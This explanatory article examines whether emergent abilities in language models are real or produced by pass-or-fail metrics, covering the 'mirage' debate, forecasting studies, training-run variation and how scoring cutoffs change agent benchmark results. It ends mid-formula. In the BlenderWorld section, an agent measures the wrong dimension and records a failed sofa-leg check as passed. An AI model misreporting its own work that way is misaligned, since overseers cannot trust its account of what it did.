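They could not query the other model families in which researchers had reported emergence, so they analysed published results. They reasoned that if emergence were a property of the model and the task, it should appear under every reasonable metric. They searched for it using the BIG-Bench project's emergence score, which divides the total change in performance across model sizes by the typical change from one size to the next. Five models of increasing size scoring 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 60% would have an emergence score of 59, but if the scores rose from 1% to 60% in equal steps, it would be 4.

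Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. When Schaeffer and colleagues used Wei's hand-made list instead, emergence appeared under only four. Two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

The significance of the 92% figure depends on what share of BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. If nine tasks in ten did, we would expect about nine jumps in ten to appear under them even if the metric made no difference. The count of 39 metrics is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them, including several scores for gender bias, do not measure ability.

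Schaeffer and colleagues also raised the problem of multiple comparisons. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, some combinations may show a jump by chance. They put the number of combinations at around a million, although those figures multiply to about 88,000. Either number is large enough to justify the warning. The risk is greatest for tasks with few questions, such as BIG-Bench's logical arguments task, which has 32.

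Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a more direct test that held the model and tasks constant. They took the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Because only the metric changed, this result doesn't depend on how common each metric is. It also agrees with the earlier finding by Wei and colleagues that LaMDA's loss improved before its accuracy did.

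But a Brier score can improve without the model getting any better at choosing the right option. A model that picks one of two options at random and gives it 90% probability has an average squared error of 0.41. A model that always gives both options 50% has an error of 0.25. Lower is better, but neither model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Wei and colleagues found signs of something similar on three multiple-choice tasks. As LaMDA models grew, their probabilities became less extreme, and the average log-probability of both correct and incorrect options rose. The two averages separated only at the size where accuracy rose substantially. Some of the smooth early improvement may therefore have come from the models becoming less overconfident rather than more knowledgeable.

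The two groups also disagreed about partial credit for generated text. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that BLEU and ROUGE are sharp metrics, so a jump under them doesn't count against the argument. BLEU, for example, multiplies the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences and takes a root. A perfect three-word answer can score zero because it has no four-word sequences. In simulations, both metrics fell steeply when the error rate per token increased slightly. This is a good answer for BLEU and ROUGE, but the analysis did not cover BLEURT, which uses a trained model to judge similarity.

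### Creating jumps in vision models

The last test worked in the opposite direction. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in vision models, so they tried to create some by changing the metric.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, trained on a standard set of photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

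Tests with handwriting gave similar results. As networks got larger, their accuracy at classifying single handwritten digits rose smoothly. When networks got credit only for classifying every digit in a group correctly, the rise looked sudden, especially if the graph included few network sizes. Transformers, a different type of network and the basis of the language models in the dispute, showed the same pattern on groups of handwritten characters.

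These experiments prove that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the published jumps in language models. Separate digits can reasonably be treated as independent, so multiplying the accuracies for each digit almost necessarily gives the accuracy for the whole sequence, but the tokens of a written answer depend on one another. The experiments also started from abilities that were known to improve smoothly, and whether language models' abilities improve that way is still in dispute.

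### The replies of Wei and Barak

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepted that performance on some tasks improves smoothly under another metric, but argued that for many tasks, exact match measures what people want. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit doesn't help test whether the model can add, and any way of assigning that credit would be arbitrary.

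This is a strong argument about how to judge a finished answer, but a metric can also help researchers forecast performance. Wei drew the same distinction, writing that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it let researchers predict the score they cared about. But he had seen no substantial evidence that it could, and his group had not been able to make such predictions from their own loss curves. He also pointed out that smoothness on some tasks doesn't imply smoothness on all, and gave an example in which the loss itself changed sharply.

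Wei conceded that accuracy might well look smooth if researchers could test models of every size. He thought the phenomenon would still be notable, because scores would be flat below some size and nobody could predict the later rise by extending the flat part. He wrote that some behaviours were unpredictable even from models trained with half the compute. The later finding that small models score slightly above zero weakens this point, because evaluators can extrapolate from a curve that is low but still has a slope. However, an ordinary test may be too small to measure that slope.

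Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, replied with an analogy in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). An athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle jumps a little higher each week, but the chance of clearing it rises sharply once the jumps approach one metre. Measuring height instead of success removes the sudden change. Barak agreed that many abrupt curves in AI disappear in the same way.

Barak didn't conclude that all emergent abilities were a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, require every step to be correct, so the sharp curve describes how often a model succeeds at what the user wants. Researchers may also not know how to break such a task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before any person or machine has solved it. Barak argued that even if they could perfectly forecast a model's loss, they might not know which tasks it would solve that a model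 trained on a tenth of the compute could not.

In the hurdle example, everyone knows in advance that height is the relevant quantity and that one metre is the cutoff. Schaeffer and colleagues had that advantage with addition, because the answer can obviously be divided into digits. It is much less obvious how to divide a mathematical proof that nobody has written. In a related objection, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the "mirage" paper didn't explain how to predict which metrics would show abrupt improvement, or when.

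### Could anyone have predicted the jump?

GPT-3's arithmetic scores allow a rough check of the formula above. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives them as 1% for the model with six billion parameters, 8% for the one with 13 billion and 80% for the one with 175 billion, which looks like a jump. Under the formula, the negative logarithm of the score should fall as a power of model size, so the two smaller models' scores are enough to predict the third. If we use the smallest model's more exact size of 6.7 billion, the formula predicts 79% for the largest.

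That is surprisingly close to the actual 80%, but the calculation was made with hindsight on one example. It is also sensitive to small errors. If the smallest model's 1% were really 0.5% or 1.5%, the prediction would be 87% or 71%. The underlying curve is smooth but steep, since every doubling in size must nearly halve the total loss on an answer. The example supports the view that researchers could have anticipated a large rise if they had known the right formula and measured the low scores precisely.

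In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. They sampled answers to each question until one passed, up to about 100,000 times, and estimated the success rate from the number of attempts. This let them detect success rates of around one in 100,000 without adding questions. The rates rose steadily with model size, even on a BIG-Bench task, guessing film titles from emojis, where researchers had reported emergence. Using the smaller models, they predicted the largest model's score on a code-writing test before training it, with a deviation of 0.05%.

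Hu and colleagues supported the premise about small tests, but they rejected the idea that changing the metric explains emergence, because a smooth alternative metric can't explain why the exact-match score rises so suddenly. Their forecast also partly answers Wei's request for evidence, although it used very precise measurements of the target score instead of a substitute. The method doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements, and some tasks improved faster than the formula allows.

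Forecasting has proved harder on multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely different scores tracked training compute. On a set of difficult science questions, the raw log-probability of the correct answer correlated with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities of the available answer options to add up to 1, that share fell to 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and accuracy tracked compute even less closely.

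The researchers traced the problem to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 40%. If it divides the other 60% equally, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers correctly, but if it puts all 60% on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. To forecast accuracy, a researcher therefore has to predict the probability the model will give each wrong option as well as the right one. The Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps in 2023, has the same problem, so a metric can make a curve smoother without making the next model's result much easier to predict.

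Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found a similar gap between loss and task scores in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, and only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The other 28 included tasks where scores jumped, fell, were noisy or showed no trend. Results also depended on the test setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer options, among other changes. Removing sudden jumps would therefore still leave many tasks unpredictable.

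### A narrow conclusion and a broad one

The experiments of 2023 support the conclusion that the choice of metric can create an apparent jump and probably created some of the published ones. They don't show that no jump is real or that people will always see new abilities coming, because finding a smooth metric for some tasks doesn't show that every task has one, or that anyone would find it in time to predict a new ability.

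Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo narrowed their conclusion as they revised the paper. In their May 2023 preprint, they called metric choice "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the final conference version, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and accepted that other abilities might genuinely appear abruptly. In both versions, they said that nothing in the paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

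Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, went further than the preprint when publicizing it. Its article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) told readers that they need not worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. It quoted Schaeffer as saying that if such a system emerged, "we should be able to see it coming". The evidence came from two arithmetic tasks, a re-analysis of BIG-Bench and some small vision networks, and none of it involved forecasting a model's abilities before it was trained.

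Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if it appears suddenly under a pass-or-fail metric and gradually under a finer one. Under Wei's definition it can, if the smaller models fail the task and the change can't be predicted from their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues used the term for sharp and unpredictable changes in a model's outputs, so for them it would not count. Both could agree on GPT-3's arithmetic scores and still disagree about whether addition had emerged.

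A single good counterexample could refute the broad claim that emergent abilities come from the choice of metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) proposes one, a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous metrics.

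## Sudden changes that remain under continuous scores

If a change stays sharp under a continuous metric, all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the sharpness. But the change might still have been predictable, and the model might still work much as it did before. Researchers have used "emergence" for four properties that can occur separately, and changing the metric affects each one differently.

| Property | Meaning | Can a new metric remove it? |
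|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | The score rises steeply over a small range of model size or training time | Yes, if the underlying improvement is gradual |
| Unpredictability | Nobody can forecast the rise from earlier scores | Only if the new metric helps to forecast the score that people care about |
| Variation between training runs | Models trained identically, apart from random choices, end up with different abilities | Sometimes, because a cutoff can exaggerate a small difference |
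| Change of mechanism | The model starts to compute its answers in a different way | No, because rescoring the answers leaves the model unchanged |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes networks whose behaviour changes suddenly even though the mechanism behind it develops gradually. The networks learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. A network first memorises its training examples, while its accuracy on new ones stays near chance. Much later, that accuracy rises sharply, but the circuit that computes the general rule grows gradually during the long plateau before the rise.

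Some researchers reserve the word "emergence" for a change of mechanism. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) would call an ability emergent only if researchers could identify a simpler internal mechanism that explains it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* adopts their view. On that definition, no score curve, smooth or sharp, can settle whether an ability is emergent.

### A threshold in training loss

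Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made an early challenge to the metric explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens, and tested checkpoints (copies saved during training) on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts its training text) rather than model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores.

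On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed. These four were MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, which are sets of multiple-choice exam questions, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

To check whether the metric was responsible for the sudden change, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. On both metrics, as on accuracy, models began to beat guessing only when their loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but a model can improve its score just by becoming less overconfident. With squared errors summed over four options, a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, so only a lower score is evidence of ability. No model with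 a loss above the threshold scored below 0.75.

They applied the same test to the 2023 LaMDA results, where the jumps had disappeared under the Brier score. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model beat the guessing baseline. That calculation depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had scaled the score.

The experiment is good evidence of a threshold but not of a jump, because scores climbed gradually once the loss was low enough. The continuous metrics still showed a flat stretch that gave no sign of the later rise, so the result is more relevant to unpredictability than to sharpness. A small test is unlikely to explain the flat stretch. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so an accuracy near 25% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and a two-point rise would have been visible.

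Scores on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, improved from the start, which is evidence against another explanation, that the models were only learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. The evidence from GSM8K is weaker because Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match, so the flat stretch in its scores could come from models having to get several steps right.

Plotting scores against loss explains why abilities appeared at different sizes in different model families, because loss, unlike size alone, reflects how much a model has learned. Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3, with 175 billion, on MMLU because it had trained on more and better-filtered text.

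Plotting scores against loss doesn't remove the threshold, though. With a fixed amount of training data, loss falls steadily as models grow, so each loss threshold corresponds to one model size, and a score that is flat when plotted against loss is also flat when plotted against model size.

The choice of horizontal axis can change how steep the rise looks. If the part of the loss that a larger model can remove is proportional to *N*^(−0.1), where *N* is the number of parameters, each tenfold increase in size cuts that part by about a fifth. Starting from 1.00, it falls to 0.79, 0.63 and then 0.50. A score that rises at a constant rate as loss falls will therefore gain less with each successive tenfold increase in size.

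Later work supports loss as a guide to average performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted mean accuracy on five benchmarks against loss and found that models of several sizes and training strategies all fell on one curve. But loss values depend on the training text and on how a model splits text into tokens, so the figure of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also cites a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but had very different abilities.

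### From log-likelihood to accuracy

"Continuous metric" can mean several things on a multiple-choice test, and they behave differently. The 2024 forecasting study by Schaeffer and colleagues traced the calculation from the smoothest metric to the least smooth. It starts with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct answer out of everything it could write. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself. Dividing that by the total probability of the listed options gives the correct answer's share, which researchers use to calculate the Brier score and accuracy.

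The table follows one question with four options through these steps, using invented probabilities.

| Quantity | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the correct answer | −3.9 | −2.8 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 2% | 6% |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 1%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 9%, 3%, 2% |
| Correct answer's share of the four options | 50% | 30% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.73 |
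| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is three times as likely to write the correct answer, but it gets the question wrong because one of the wrong options gained even more probability. Similar shifts are common in real models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as training compute increases. For a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the incorrect options could vary by several orders of magnitude.

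Undoing the logarithm never changes which model ranks higher, so the problem arises only when the calculation includes the wrong options. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve it, because the effects of probability moving from one wrong option to another don't cancel out. Such a move changes the result only when one of those options is close to overtaking the correct answer. The researchers thought it might be possible to forecast the probability of every wrong option on every question, but did not show that it was.

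The log-likelihood is therefore the easiest of these scores to forecast, but it can improve while a model gets no better at choosing. For this reason, Du and colleagues rejected the log-likelihood of the correct option as a measure of multiple-choice ability. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that loss fell smoothly on every task as models grew, including tasks where accuracy stayed flat. The proportional change in loss was about 48 times that in accuracy on MMLU, but only about a quarter of that in accuracy on arithmetic.

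### Training the same model many times

Graphs of ability against model size usually show one training run per size because training is expensive, but small models can be trained many times. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 copies of a transformer at each of several sizes to add numbers. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers.

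At many sizes, the copies fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer sums well and one that handled them badly. A simplified example shows how this can create a jump. Suppose that failing runs score 5% and successful runs score 90%, and that the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average over many runs rises in equal steps, from 13.5% to 81.5%. But a researcher who trains one model per size will see only scores of 5% and 90%. There is a 57% chance that the graph will show a single clean jump, and a 41% chance that a larger model will do worse than a smaller one. Repeating the experiment could put the jump at a different size.

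In the addition experiments too, the most common score rose suddenly as networks got larger, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. There was also a real threshold, since networks with one layer never learned to handle longer sums, however wide they were. Successful runs formed a separate cluster as soon as they appeared, at a minimum size well below the one at which most runs succeeded.

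Exact match could have produced the clusters, since one wrong digit makes a 40-digit sum count as wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the loss on the worst token in each answer and averaged it over all the sums. The clusters remained under this score, which has no cutoff. The score is still demanding, because one bad token determines the whole answer's score.

A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers took the open model Qwen2.5 in a version with 0.5 billion parameters, randomised its last attention layer and output layer, and trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0%. At 10%, the copies formed two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above. Above 20%, all copies scored around the guessing level or better. The clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, where a statistical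 test rejected the hypothesis that the distribution had a single peak (*p* < 0.001). The distribution of loss on the training text had only one peak, so the clusters didn't just reflect how much the copies had learned overall.

These clusters reflect a fairly basic skill. A copy that scored near 0%, which is worse than guessing, had failed to learn the multiple-choice format. The copies also shared nearly all their starting weights, so they may have varied less than 80 models trained from scratch would have.

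In a third experiment, the training examples fit both the correct rule for forming English questions and a simpler, wrong one. Three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but chance still determined which one they learned.

### Sudden changes during training

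Researchers can also follow one model as it trains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a score for how much a model benefits from earlier text: the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th. In the models studied, this score changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. During the same period, the models developed "induction heads", components that continue a repeated sequence by looking back at its first occurrence. The overall loss showed only a small bump, so an abrupt change in one ability can be almost invisible in an average over all text.

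In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such internal changes cause the change in ability. They used ten training runs of Pythia, a family of open models, at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing varied between runs, but larger models learned earlier on average. Every run at 160 and 410 million parameters learned to continue the sequence, while some runs of smaller models never did.

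The researchers then took the attention patterns of 16 heads, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, from the checkpoint just after the rise and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. The earlier checkpoint then showed most of the improvement. This is direct evidence that its own attention patterns had been limiting its performance, which comparing metrics could not have shown. However, the tasks were elementary, and Baherwani and colleagues tested no model with more than a billion parameters.

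Larger models can also lose an ability and regain it. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models three simple arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, and then asked for 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that follows the pattern answers 4. The open model OLMo3-32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

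The swings remained when Wen and colleagues measured the difference between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers, and scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout. The model probably hadn't forgotten how to subtract. The same two habits lead to different answers on every question in the test, so many answers can change together when the balance between the habits shifts. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity and that recent training data determines which wins, but this remains a hypothesis.

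Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for transitions in a much smaller model, a transformer with 3.6 million parameters trained to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. Around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training text), statistics on how regularly correct words appeared changed sharply, while the loss curves stayed smooth. The average correct word grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed.

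This is weak evidence against the metric explanation, even though Hong and Hong describe their statistics as continuous. A word counted as correct only if it appeared in the training text, so one wrong character could make it incorrect. The model also normally wrote the most probable character at each point, so a tiny change in probabilities could change the output. Both rules can turn gradual learning into a sharp rise.

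### What defenders of the metric explanation can reply

A continuous metric can still exaggerate a change. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo blamed nonlinear metrics as well as discontinuous ones, and probability is a nonlinear function of loss. If the loss on a token falls in equal steps from 7 to 5, 3 and 1, the token's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.7%, 5% and 37%. Some of the sharpness that Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia could come from plotting probability instead of its logarithm, and so could some of the swings in OLMo3.

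Scores based on the logarithm behave better. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found generally smoother trends with bits per byte (the loss on the correct answer, adjusted for its length) than with accuracy. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, the same score remained informative on tasks where accuracy was close to chance. Defenders can also point to a method that makes some thresholds more predictable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes how researchers have trained smaller models further on a task so that the ability appears earlier, then used the shift to estimate when it will appear without the extra training.

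The experiments with many seeds also offer the defenders some support. Zhao and colleagues found that the chance of success mostly changed gradually with size, so a forecaster with enough runs could extrapolate that chance, even though any single run would still either succeed or fail.

Scores also appear to change smoothly across large collections of models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition on any of the twelve, although some curves rose and fell. But the models had different designs and training data, and if each family had a sharp threshold at a different size, combining them would still produce a gradual curve.

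This reply is more convincing against results that use probabilities or correct words than against sudden changes in the loss itself. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on a puzzle in which each output depended on three of 16 inputs. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped as the network learned which inputs mattered for one of the outputs. When the researchers steered the network's attention towards the right inputs, the plateaus disappeared. The survey also describes how Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a critical share of biographies, models memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. That transition also appeared in the loss, as did the clusters in the Qwen experiment.

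In his monograph, Zhilin Zhao argues that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives a change of metric, questions and prompt, and a search for the underlying mechanism. Few of these studies meet all four conditions, and those with the best evidence about mechanisms used small models or simple tasks. For the largest models, even the variation between training runs is mostly unknown, because training many copies would cost too much.

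## What the scoring rule changes in recent measurements of AI agents

The clearest way to isolate the effect of a scoring rule is to apply two rules to the same outputs, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo did with GPT-3's sums. Several recent evaluations of AI agents allow this comparison on much harder tasks, such as planning a trip, building a 3D scene or training a neural network. In these evaluations, the choice of rule changes the scores a lot but the ranking of models only a little. How much it changes the trend across successive models depends on how close those models are to the cutoff for passing.

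### Everyday tasks at five cutoffs

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 77 everyday tasks on the live web, such as comparing products, planning trips and gathering research. Each agent was a model running in a *harness*, the software that lets it browse, run commands and save files.

Most tasks have many acceptable answers, so the benchmark specifies requirements instead of a single answer. In one task, the agent recommends one to three studios to rent. It can choose any studios as long as it calculates the costs correctly, the costs stay under the user's cap, and each quoted rent appears on the property's own listing page. Tasks have 7.6 such requirements on average. Programs check arithmetic and file formats, and a grader model compares the agent's claims with the pages it cites.

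A judge model reads the findings from these checks and scores each part of the deliverable, about four parts per task, from 1 (missing or mostly unsatisfactory) to 5 (fully satisfactory). The task score is the weighted average of the part scores, as a percentage of 5. An agent passes if its task score is at least 85% and every part scores at least 3. Huang and colleagues call the share of passes a "strict pass rate", but it is a threshold score, so an agent can pass with several parts short of full marks, or with a citation that failed its check.

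If a task has four equally weighted parts, each scored out of 5, every point lost lowers the total score by 5 percentage points. An agent with one 5 and three 4s scores 85% and passes, while an agent with four 4s scores 80% and fails. A missing part still gets 1 out of 5, so any submission in the right format earns at least 20%. A submission in the wrong format gets 0.

Huang and colleagues recalculated the pass rate at five cutoffs. Over all runs, the pass rate fell from 53.86% at a 75% cutoff to 31.72% at 85% and 7.38% at 95%. The table includes some individual models, all at high reasoning effort.

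| Pass rate (%) at a cutoff of | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs, 19 configurations | 53.9 | 44.1 | 31.7 | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | 75.3 | 54.5 | 33.8 | 11.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.8 | 74.0 | 54.5 | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.0 | 67.5 | 49.4 | 33.8 | 10.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.2 | 68.8 | 49.4 | 29.9 | 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62.3 | 58.4 | 39.0 | 19.5 | 6.5 |
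| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.3 | 50.6 | 42.9 | 29.9 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.0 | 28.6 | 22.1 | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The paper also gives an overall pass rate of 32.30% at the 85% cutoff, across all 1,771 runs from 23 configurations. The 31.72% rate covers only the 1,463 runs on the main leaderboard, which leaves out four extra configurations that varied GPT-6 Sol's reasoning effort. Those four passed 108 of their 308 runs, a slightly higher rate than average.

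With the same deliverables, Opus 5.5 passes 66 of the 77 tasks at the lowest cutoff and 9 at the highest. Huang and colleagues chose 85% because it requires an average above 4, so some parts must be fully satisfactory. This is sensible, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether users would accept the work, so its data don't favour 85% over 80%, where the overall pass rate is 12 points higher.

Almost all the strictness comes from the cutoff on the average. Only five more runs would pass without the second condition, that every part must get at least 3. Raising that minimum to 4 would lower the pass rate to 28.78%.

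The pass rate is so sensitive to the cutoff because the best agents lose most of their marks one point at a time. In four high-scoring configurations, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, about 43% of parts got a 5, 41% got a 4 and only 16% got less. In six low-cost configurations, the shares were 24%, 34% and 43%. The best agents' most common research error was a claim that went slightly beyond its source. For example, Opus 5.5 proposed a newsletter referral scheme with rewards ranging from a public mention to store credit, but the page it cited supported only the public mention. An agent usually loses one point for such an error, which may be enough to fail a task at one cutoff and not at the next.

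Scores on live-web tasks also depend on the grading date. Huang and colleagues regraded the same outputs after prices and availability had changed, and the average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30. Comparing an old agent's stored score with a new agent's fresh one could therefore be misleading, although a later rerun of three agents did not change their ranking.

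### Near misses in 3D modelling

A benchmark with yes-or-no criteria allows a more direct count of near misses than EverydayBench, whose judge scores each part of the work by degree. *BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to build 223 scenes and objects in Blender, an open-source 3D program. Each task has 6 to 22 criteria, with an average of 11.9. Criteria have weights of 1, 2 or 3, but 83% have the top weight, so the weighted proportional score is close to the share of criteria met.

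GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 94 tasks and missed exactly one on 64. Opus 5 met every criterion on 57 and missed exactly one on 51. Tasks with a single missed criterion made up half of GPT-6 Astra's failures under all-or-nothing scoring and about three in ten of Opus 5's.

| Scoring rule | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every criterion met | 94 tasks (42%) | 57 tasks (26%) | 17 points |
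| At most one criterion missed | 158 tasks (71%) | 108 tasks (48%) | 22 points |
| At least 90% of the weight | 143 tasks (64%) | 85 tasks (38%) | 26 points |
| Proportional, weighted | 87.3% | 80.9% | 6 points |

GPT-6 Astra leads under all four scoring rules, but its margin ranges from 6 to 26 points. The two threshold rules give different counts. For example, an agent that misses one of nine equally weighted criteria scores 89%, which passes the first threshold but fails the second.

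Fang and colleagues caution that a single missed criterion may not be easy to fix, because one criterion can combine several conditions that an answer must all meet. A proportional score can therefore still be all-or-nothing within a criterion. The size of a defect is also a poor guide to whether an agent will fix it. One task asked for a sofa with wooden legs 150 mm long, plus casters. Opus 5 made the legs 102 mm long and added 48 mm casters. It then measured the combined height of legs and casters, found 150 mm and recorded the check as passed. The legs would have been easy to lengthen, but the agent was checking the wrong measurement.

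The counts also show how much failures cluster. If GPT-6 Astra had an independent 87.3% chance of meeting each criterion, it would complete a 12-criterion task about 20% of the time. It actually completed 42% of tasks. The corresponding figures are 8% and 26% for Opus 5, and about 0.2% and 5% for the older Opus 4.8. Part of this gap arises because rubrics vary in length and short ones are easier to complete. The rest suggests that models do very well on some tasks and badly on others.

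Different models also do well on different tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 both fully completed 40 tasks. GPT-6 Astra alone fully completed another 54, and Opus 5 alone another 17. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest proportional score of the 13 models, fully completed one task, which GPT-6 Astra had failed.

### How the cutoff changes apparent progress

EverydayBench's results for four OpenAI models show how the cutoff can change a trend. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol pass 39%, 62%, 62% and 79% of tasks at the 75% cutoff, and 9%, 30%, 19% and 30% at the 90% cutoff. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, the pass rate rises 17 points at the 75% cutoff but doesn't change at the 90% cutoff.

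Both results are compatible with real improvement, since the newer model may have turned poor deliverables into fairly good ones without producing more excellent ones. But with one run on each of 77 tasks, each task is worth 1.3 points, and even the 17-point gain is only a little over twice its standard error.

The cutoff also changes the measured effect of reasoning effort. When GPT-6 Sol's effort rises from low to medium, its pass rate goes up by 13 points at the 75% cutoff but down by one point at 85%. A buyer deciding whether to pay for the extra reasoning could reach opposite conclusions depending on which figure they saw.

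### From graded scores to a time horizon

METR's time horizon is a better-known measure of the trend, and it too depends on a cutoff. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes people. Of the 170 tasks, 66 were single steps that take a person a few seconds, 97 took between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. For most of the tasks, they timed skilled people and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts.

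The next step turns each run into a pass or a fail. The shortest tasks have a right answer, so they need no conversion. Many longer tasks produce a graded score, such as how fast a program runs after the agent has optimised it. For most of these, a run passes if it reaches the target score that the human testers also had to reach. For the eight-hour problems, the cutoff is the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours. An agent that gets 95% of the way to that average scores 0, the same as an agent that submits nothing.

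Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve to each model's passes and fails:

P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

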